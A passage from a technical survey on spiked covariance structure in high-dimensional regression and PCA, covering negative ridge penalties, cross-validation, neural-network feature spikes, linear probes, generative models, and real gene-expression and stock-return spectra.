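where ξ is a number large enough to keep all the weights positive and stable. This lowers the effective floor from γτ to about ξτ√γ. For one spike with b = 1, the bound on the signal error falls from γ²τ²/ℓ to ξ²γτ²/ℓ, while the noise cost of the tail rises from σ²/γ to σ²/ξ². With k spikes, ξ² can be as small as a constant times n/k before this cost exceeds the σ²k/n that the spikes add anyway. The penalty of −800 in Example B corresponds to ξ = 6.3.

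Dmitry Kobak and co-authors reported in 2020 that the best penalty for some real high-dimensional data is zero or negative, and proved that this can happen with one spike. *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ₂ Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* (2020) derives the limiting risk for more general covariance matrices and explains why the best penalty can be negative there too. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) gives the plainest explanation, which is that noisy features already shrink the coefficients, and when they shrink them too much, a negative penalty helps by reversing part of the shrinkage. *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) studies how the sign of the best penalty depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, p/n, the correlations between features and the direction of β.

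### More features that measure the same thing

In the formulas so far, extra dimensions raise the floor while the spike stays the same. Hastie and colleagues study a latent-space model in which the outcome depends on d independent hidden variables, and each feature is a combination of these variables plus noise of variance 1. Every extra feature therefore also carries information about the hidden variables. They choose the combinations so that the hidden variables add 1 to the variance of every feature and all d spikes equal 1 + p/d.

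In this model, the risk of the minimum-norm interpolator keeps falling as p/n rises above 1, and it is lowest when p/n is largest, because each feature is a noisy measurement of the same d variables and the noise averages out over many features. As in the earlier example of equally correlated variables, the floor and the spikes grow together, and here the ratio of the floor to each spike settles at about d/n. In the paper's examples n is 20d, so the built-in penalty is about 5% of each spike. With many features and no outcome noise, this penalty leaves about 0.3% of the signal unexplained in the limit.

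Hastie and colleagues also find that when p/n is large, the best ridge penalty tends to zero, even with some noise in the outcome. When there are very many features, their own noise makes the regression almost the same as ridge regression on the d hidden variables with a penalty of d/n = 0.05. In the paper's noisy example, the hidden variables contribute a variance of 1 to the outcome and the noise contributes 0.01, so the formula for the best penalty without spikes gives an ideal penalty on the hidden variables of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The features' noise already supplies a hundred times that. The paper's theory and simulations cover only positive penalties, and a negative one would probably do slightly better.

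*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (2026) shows that, for data with one spike, a two-layer linear network trained by continuous gradient descent from very small starting weights has the same limiting error as the minimum-norm interpolator.

### When new data differ from the training data

The interpolator fits the training noise with coefficients in the tail directions, so it predicts well only if new samples have little variance in those directions. In *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) let the covariance matrix of new samples differ from that of the training samples, while β stays the same. They prove that ridge regression and the interpolator keep their usual rate of error if the new variance along the spike directions and the overall size of the new tail are each at most a constant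 multiple of their training values. The training tail still needs a high effective rank, but the new tail can have any shape.

Ridge regression can do badly if new samples have much more variance in the tail directions than the training data. In one counterexample, the training data have a few eigenvalues of 1, about √n eigenvalues of order 1/√n, and zeros elsewhere, while new samples have variance 1 in every direction. The risk of ridge regression is then at least of order 1/√n for every positive penalty. The risk of PCR is of order 1/n if β lies in the leading directions, because PCR puts almost no weight on the tail.

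This advantage depends on accurate eigenvectors. Tang and colleagues bound PCR's error using the ratio of the training data's effective rank to n, and this ratio has to be small. In Example B, only the spike of 10,000 comes close to meeting that condition. For the spike of 1,000, half the sample eigenvector's squared length lies in the tail. Without outcome noise, floor-corrected PCR has a signal error of about 1 if new samples resemble the training data. If the new samples' variance in every tail direction rises from 1 to 100, the error rises to about 100. The interpolator's error rises only from 250 to 275, because its shrunken coefficients also put less weight on the tail. PCR is still more accurate here, but it is more sensitive to the shift.

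Li and Sonthalia show that if the outcome's dependence on the hidden cause differs between training and test data, the risk grows without limit as the spike grows. No method trained only on the training data could avoid this, because the error comes from the change in that dependence.

In some cases, however, the change is known and easy to repair. LaBonte, Lai and Muthukumar (2025), in *Task Shift*, train the minimum-norm interpolator on yes-or-no labels that record only the sign of the outcome, and then ask it to predict the outcome itself. The labels contain no information about scale, so this fails. But for a level floor, their formulas imply that each true coefficient is multiplied by about

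(0.8/√V) · ℓ/(ℓ + a),

where V is the variance of the outcome and ℓ is the variance of the feature. The second factor is the familiar shrinkage from the tail, and the first is the same for every feature. If only a few features matter and all the features are uncorrelated, the largest fitted coefficients therefore identify them, and a small number of samples with real outcomes is enough to estimate their coefficients properly.

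### What cross-validation can replace

An analyst who only wants to predict can often do so without estimating the spikes, the tail or the number of components. The case is simplest when the signal lies on spikes far above the floor. If every spike is at least ten times the floor and p is far above n, the interpolator loses less than 1% of the signal and adds little noise. As with PCR, 100 samples are enough when a hidden cause gives every pair of features a correlation of 0.1.

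When the floor is too high for that, the analyst can choose a ridge penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training outcome from a model fitted to the other n − 1 samples. This doesn't require n separate fits. If G = (XXᵀ + nαI)⁻¹, the error in predicting sample i from the others is

(Gy)ᵢ/Gᵢᵢ.

Hastie and colleagues show that this shortcut also works for the minimum-norm interpolator, where α = 0. The algebra also holds for negative penalties if −α is below the smallest eigenvalue of the Gram matrix. The analyst can therefore try penalties on both sides of zero with one n by n matrix, and use the prediction errors to judge whether the built-in penalty is too strong. In Example B with the spike of 1,000 and equal signal and noise, the total expected squared error is about 1,254 with no penalty and 1,061 with a penalty of −800. An average of 100 squared errors has a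 standard error of about 14%, but much of that cancels when comparing two penalties on the same samples.

Hastie and colleagues prove that, as n and p grow, cross-validation does as well as the best fixed penalty. They prove this only for features with equal variances and no correlation, a random β and positive penalties. A negative penalty close to the edge of the bulk needs more caution, because a small change in the smallest eigenvalue then changes the weights a lot.

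Cross-validation can also choose between ridge regression and PCR, or set the number of components and the size of the floor correction. If the choice involves PCA, the analyst must repeat the PCA without the left-out samples, because including them inflates their scores. Cross-validation can't replace an estimate of a spike when the question is how large the spike is, as in a study of how much variance a hidden cause explains. It also can't detect a shift in future data, because every left-out sample comes from the training distribution. If the samples are correlated over time, leaving out one at a time makes the errors look too small, so the analyst should leave out whole blocks of consecutive samples.

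## Applying the results to neural-network features and real spectra

Training a neural network can create spikes in the covariance matrix of its features. In a two-layer network, an input x with d entries feeds p hidden units. Unit j outputs the feature σ(wⱼᵀx), where wⱼ is the unit's weight vector and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. The prediction is a weighted sum of the p features. Once the hidden weights stop changing, fitting that sum is linear regression on p features, so the earlier results apply with γ = p/n.

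### How a gradient step creates a spike

Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022), in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, study the first step of gradient descent from random weights. The untrained network predicts values near zero, so its errors nearly equal the outcomes, and the gradient for every hidden unit is close to a multiple of the same vector, Xᵀy/n. The step therefore adds a nearly rank-one matrix to the weights. If the step is large enough, one singular value of the weight matrix leaves the bulk.

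The vector Xᵀy/n estimates the linear part of the target function, and with few samples it is mostly noise. Suppose the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, the outcome is exactly uᵀx, and s is the step size times the average slope of σ. The added matrix then has squared size

θ² = s²(1 + d/n),

of which only s² comes from u. The singular value leaves the bulk when θ⁴ exceeds p/d. With s = 2 and p = d, the bulk ends at 2. If n is four times d, the top singular value is 2.7 and its direction has an overlap of 0.64 with u. If n is a quarter of d, the singular value rises to 4.7 but the overlap falls to 0.19. Fewer samples make this spike easier to see and less accurate, because the noise in Xᵀy/n adds to its size.

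Wang, Wu and Fan (2024), in *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, study how a spike in the weights carries over to the features. If σ has variance 1 and average slope b, the covariance matrix of the features on fresh data is close to b²WᵀW + (1 − b²)I, where W is the d by p weight matrix. Its tail is uneven because W is mostly random. They prove that the sample eigenvalue of a spike converges to the value given by the uneven-tail formula for ρ, confirming a conjecture by Ba and colleagues. With p = d, b² = 0.8 and γ = 4, the tail eigenvalues run from 0.2 to 3.4. This spread raises the detection threshold from 3 to 4.9 and the upper edge of the bulk from 9 to 11.4. A learned direction therefore has to pass one threshold in the weights and another in the features.

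Both papers let n, d and p grow in fixed ratios, which can be any positive numbers. The theorems therefore cover p > n, but not p/n growing without bound. Both papers also assume Gaussian inputs and a fixed number of gradient steps, and compute the features on data not used in training.

*A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step* (Moniri, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses the same limit but lets the step size grow like n^α. One spike appears for α below 1/4, two for α between 1/4 and 1/3, and three for α between 1/3 and 3/8. The first spike carries the linear part of the target and the second adds the quadratic part, so a network with one spike can't learn a curved function. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) extends the analysis to many steps, where the spikes depend on the random starting weights.

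A visible spike does not necessarily improve prediction. *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step* (2024) finds that larger and better-aligned spikes lower the test error. But Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, show that training on one fresh sample at a time also creates spikes in the part of the weights orthogonal to every direction that affects the outcome. In their simulation with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, the largest eigenvalue of that part reached about 63, far above the initial bulk edge of 4. Freezing the directions of that part and training everything else lowered the test error. Wang and colleagues report that some choices of σ produce uninformative spikes even in an untrained network.

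Spikes in the inputs can make a nonlinear target easier to learn. *Learning in the Presence of Low-Dimensional Structure* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2023) considers a target that is a polynomial of the coordinate along the spike, with n proportional to d. Kernel ridge regression, which uses fixed features, can learn a cubic only if the spike grows at least as fast as d^(2/3), which is about 460 when d is 10,000. If the cubic has a linear component, a trained two-layer network can learn it when the spike grows as any positive power of d, however small.

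### How many pretrained directions to keep

A linear probe is a linear regression on features from a pretrained network. Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representation Size*, model it in two stages. The analyst runs PCA on nᵤ unlabelled samples, keeps the leading directions, and then regresses the outcome on them using a separate labelled sample. The first direction has an overlap χ with the spike, computed with γ = p/nᵤ, so it contains no signal unless

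nᵤ > pτ²/(ℓ − τ)².

The reported results fall into three regimes when the outcome depends only on the spike. With few labelled and few unlabelled samples, keeping all the directions is best, because PCA can't tell which ones matter. With many unlabelled but few labelled samples, keeping a few directions is best. With many labelled samples, the regression can use nearly all the directions.

Example A shows where the first regime ends and the second begins. Suppose the 100 samples have noise-free outcomes and β lies along the spike. Regression on all 400 directions then leaves 8.3% of the predictable variance unexplained. Regression on a single direction from a separate PCA leaves less unexplained once that PCA has about 75 unlabelled samples. If the outcomes have noise of variance 1, about 52 unlabelled samples are enough.

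Njaradi and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from different stages of training. They projected the models' internal features onto the leading principal components and trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences. With 2,000 labelled sentences, models with more pretraining did best with fewer components. With many more labels, accuracy kept rising as they added components. With only about 100 labels, the best number of components was also high. The first two results fit the theory, and Njaradi and colleagues attribute the third to weak alignment between the task and the leading directions. The test is loose because it uses training time as a proxy for nᵤ, and longer training changes the features as well as how accurately PCA can find their directions.

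### Training a linear network on spiked inputs

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* analyzes how a two-layer linear network trains from very small initial weights. With unlimited data, the weights first grow along Σβ, the vector of covariances between the inputs and the outcome, and then turn towards β.

In the paper's main example, the spike is 21, the tail is 1, and β is 73 degrees from the spike direction. Multiplying β by Σ stretches it along the spike, so Σβ is only 9 degrees from that direction. The first phase therefore fits little except the spike, but this explains 71% of the outcome's variance. The second phase is slower because the remaining direction has little variance. A larger or better-aligned spike makes the training error fall faster at the start.

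The proof of the two phases keeps the dimension fixed as n grows, and the simulation uses 30 dimensions and 10,000 samples. When p exceeds n, the weights instead start to grow along Xᵀy/n. If β = u and the outcomes are noise-free, this vector's overlap with the spike direction is about ℓ/(ℓ + γτ), the same as for a sample eigenvector above a level floor. In Example A, this overlap is 0.69.

For p > n, the final test error equals that of the minimum-norm interpolator and has no threshold in the sample size. In Example A, the network leaves 44% of the predictable variance unexplained when the cosine between β and the spike direction is 0.3, and 8.3% when they are aligned. In the aligned case, the unexplained share falls smoothly as n grows and reaches 10% at about 90 samples.

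### Recovering hidden directions in a generative model

A generative model that has learned its training distribution should produce new samples rather than copies of its training data. Zahra Kadkhodaie and co-authors trained pairs of image generators on separate sets of photographs. With enough photographs, the two generators in each pair produced nearly the same new image from the same random input. In *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, Maillard and Goldt (2026) ask what such agreement implies, using a model simple enough to solve. The model estimates a covariance matrix from n samples, then generates new samples by multiplying random Gaussian vectors by the matrix's square root.

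They measure three things:

- **Memorisation** is the cosine between a generated sample and the most similar training sample. When p is far above n, it is about √(2 ln n/n), or 0.30 for 100 samples. (Without regularisation, every generated sample is still a weighted sum of training samples.)
- **Convergence** is the cosine between the outputs of two models trained on separate data and given the same random input. In the limit it is at most n/p when n is below p.
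- **Recovery** is the cosine between the two models' leading eigenvectors. Its limit is χ, since each eigenvector has a cosine of √χ with the true direction.

In Example A, convergence is only about 0.23 but recovery is 0.625, so the two models agree on the main hidden direction long before they agree on whole samples. The order reverses when the spike is weak. With a spike of 1.2 and a tail of 1, recovery stays at zero until n exceeds 25p, by which point convergence is 0.99. Two generators can therefore produce almost identical outputs while both fail to recover a real hidden cause.

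For Example A's spike of 9 in 400 dimensions, the three studies imply very different sample sizes:

| Goal | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| The leading eigenvector contains some signal | 7 |
| One pretrained direction beats all 400, given 100 noise-free labels | about 75 unlabelled |
| A linear network explains 90% of an aligned signal | about 90 |
| Two generative models' leading directions have a cosine of 0.9 | about 510 |

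The first number is only a rough guide, because a limiting formula can't be accurate with seven samples.

### Gene expression and stock returns

In *Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models*, Aoshima and Yata (2017) estimated the leading eigenvalues of six gene-expression data sets, each with two groups of samples and far fewer samples than genes. They subtracted the floor from the first eigenvalue before computing its share of the total variance. If this share is f, the ratio of floor to spike is about (1 − f)/(nf), which gives the expected angle of the first eigenvector. They also estimated the first eigenvalue's share of the sum of squared eigenvalues, which together with f determines m, the effective number of tail directions. The table shows one group from each data set.

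| Group | Genes | Samples | Share f | Expected angle | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placenta or blood | 1,413 | 104 | 64% | 4° | 65 |
| Follicular lymphoma | 7,129 | 19 | 39% | 16° | 66 |
| Colon tumour | 2,000 | 40 | 15% | 20° | 40 |
| Breast cancer, good outcome | 2,905 | 111 | 11% | 15° | 30 |
| Breast cancer, luminal | 47,293 | 84 | 9% | 19° | 100 |
| Myeloma, no bone lesions | 12,625 | 36 | 4% | 40° | 250 |

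Aoshima and Yata observed that the first several eigenvalues are much larger than the rest in all the data sets except myeloma. The first eigenvector should be fairly accurate in those five if the second eigenvalue is well below the first. *Two-sample tests for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (2016) finds a similarly dominant first eigenvalue in leukaemia data with 7,129 genes and groups of 47 and 25 patients.

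However, the tail does not fit the simple model. If it were flat, m would be in the thousands, but here m is often close to the number of samples. Part of the reason is that m is calculated by treating every eigenvalue after the first as tail, including any further spikes. Even so, an analyst should not assume a flat tail or use a flat-tail cutoff with such data; the harmonic-mean correction is safer.

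Stock returns have one clear spike, the movement of the whole market. *Spurious Information in Large Markets* (2026) examined correlations between industries in 2025, with about five observations per industry. The largest eigenvalue was 24.4 and accounted for half the variance, while the estimated edge of the bulk was 1.05. Four more eigenvalues exceeded the edge, but the fifth was borderline. In other periods, the number above the edge ranged from 4 to 9. When one direction accounts for half the variance, the ratio of floor to spike is about 1/n for n independent observations, so 20 would be enough to estimate the market direction to within about 13 degrees.

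*Sectoral inter-dependencies drive the loss of structural balance in signed financial networks* (2026) uses fewer observations than stocks and finds eight eigenvalues outside the bulk. Shuffling each stock's returns produced a few eigenvalues slightly above the theoretical edge, but no pronounced outliers. Using 13 years of returns, *Recovering Structural Organization in Noisy Correlation Networks* (2026) counts 10 eigenvalues above the edge for the NIFTY 200 index of Indian shares, 12 for the NIFTY 500 and 16 for the S&P 500. These counts are less certain than the market spike because they rely on an edge formula for a flat tail. In the 2025 industry data, the bulk was more concentrated near zero than that formula predicts.

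### Spectra with no gap

The eigenvalues of language-model features often have no clear gap. Njaradi and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of Pythia's features roughly follow a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k^(−α). *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) uses the same form for the activations inside other language models. Passing data through random features doesn't create a gap either. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (Paquette, Xiao and Zhu, 2026) proves that such features have the same exponent α as their inputs, up to logarithmic corrections, when α exceeds 1.

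When eigenvalues follow a power law, the ratio of neighbouring eigenvalues approaches 1 as rank increases. No rank separates the spikes from the tail, so the number of spikes has no definite value. Which other quantities an analyst can estimate depends on the exponent α.

If α is above 1, the leading eigenvalues hold most of the variance however large p becomes. The eigenvalues after the k-th produce a floor of about

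k/((α − 1)n)

times the k-th eigenvalue. With α = 1.5 and 100 samples, that is roughly 2% for the first eigenvalue and 20% for the tenth. The directions become unreliable sooner. By the earlier formula for spikes of similar size, sampling error rotates the first eigenvector towards the second by about 5 degrees, the fifth towards the sixth by 21 and the tenth towards the eleventh by 40. For equity returns, *A Spectral Generalisation of the Variance Ratio* (2026) likewise finds stable eigenvectors where the gaps are large and substantial rotation where they are small. This mixing does little harm to prediction, because the directions involved have similar variances.

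If α is well below 1, the tail dominates. With α = 0.3, 100,000 dimensions and 100 samples, the floor is about 45 times the first eigenvalue, and even that eigenvalue is below the detection threshold. The tail is nearly as flat as in Example B, and PCA can't recover any of the top eigenvectors.

The total variance is easy to estimate in both cases. It is also easy to estimate how much variance k sample components capture in held-out data, and to estimate a prediction method's error by cross-validation, since neither requires a boundary between spikes and tail. One can also estimate α, but the estimate depends on the range of ranks used for the fit. *Spectral Lens* (2026) moves this range to higher ranks for larger models. With fewer samples than dimensions, the range should stop well before rank (α − 1)n, where the floor becomes as large as the eigenvalues.

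In image data, a power-law spectrum can make agreement between leading eigenvectors misleading. When Maillard and Goldt fitted their linear model to separate sets of celebrity photographs, the leading eigenvectors agreed closely even with few photographs, because broad, low-frequency patterns have high variance in any collection of images. To remove this effect, they converted the photographs to Fourier coefficients, which measure patterns at different spatial frequencies, and rescaled each coefficient to variance 1. The leading eigenvectors of the rescaled data agreed only when the number of photographs exceeded a fairly sharp threshold. As a control, they randomised the phase of each coefficient, which preserves the power law but destroys correlations between coefficients. The leading eigenvectors then still agreed without rescaling, but no longer agreed with it.

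### Checks on a real data set

**Split the sample.** Divide the samples into random halves, run PCA on each, and compute the cosine c between the two leading eigenvectors, ignoring its sign. For a level floor, the overlap of the full-sample eigenvector with the true direction is about

2c/(1 + c).

In Example A, c should be about 0.44, which gives an overlap of 0.61, close to the true value of 0.625. Two unrelated directions have a typical cosine of 1/√p, which is 0.003 in Example B. For the spike of 100 in that example, c is only about 0.04, but this is twelve times the chance value, so the estimated direction contains real signal but is very inaccurate. If two eigenvalues are close, it is better to compare the planes that their eigenvectors span than the individual eigenvectors.

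A single extreme sample can affect only one half, so this check exposes it. Errors that affect many samples, such as differences between laboratories, appear in both halves and look like real structure. For data in time order, the halves should be separate blocks of time.

**Compare variances on held-out data.** Run PCA on one part of the data and measure the variance of the rest along each sample eigenvector. A large drop from the sample eigenvalue shows how much of it was noise. The two numbers also give an estimate of the spike. Since Dey and Lee's result puts the held-out variance near ℓ²/ρ, and the sample eigenvalue is near ρ,

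ℓ ≈ √(sample eigenvalue × held-out variance).

In Example A this is √(13.5 × 6) = 9. The formula doesn't require estimating the tail, and it holds for uneven tails. But it also gives a positive number for pure noise. With a flat tail, the largest noise eigenvalue in Example A is 9 and the held-out variance along its eigenvector is 1, so the formula gives √(9 × 1) = 3, which is the detection threshold. The analyst should therefore first check that the held-out variance is clearly above the average variance per dimension.

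**Repeat at several sample sizes.** Above the threshold, ρ is a straight line in 1/n that meets the axis at ℓ, whatever the shape of the tail. If λ(n) is the top eigenvalue with n samples, this gives the estimate

ℓ ≈ 2λ(n) − λ(n/2),

where λ(n/2) is an average over random halves. In Example A, the expected top eigenvalues with 25, 50 and 100 samples are 27, 18 and 13.5, and both pairs give 9. With no spike, the top eigenvalues would be near 25, 14.7 and 9, and the estimate would fall from 4.3 to 3.3. An estimate that keeps falling as n grows is a sign of noise.

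The analyst can also count the eigenvalues above the estimated edge at each sample size. With a few well-separated spikes, the count stops rising once n is large enough to detect them all. If the count is still rising at the full sample size, it reflects the number of samples more than the population. A curve of held-out variance against the number of components is then more informative than any single count.
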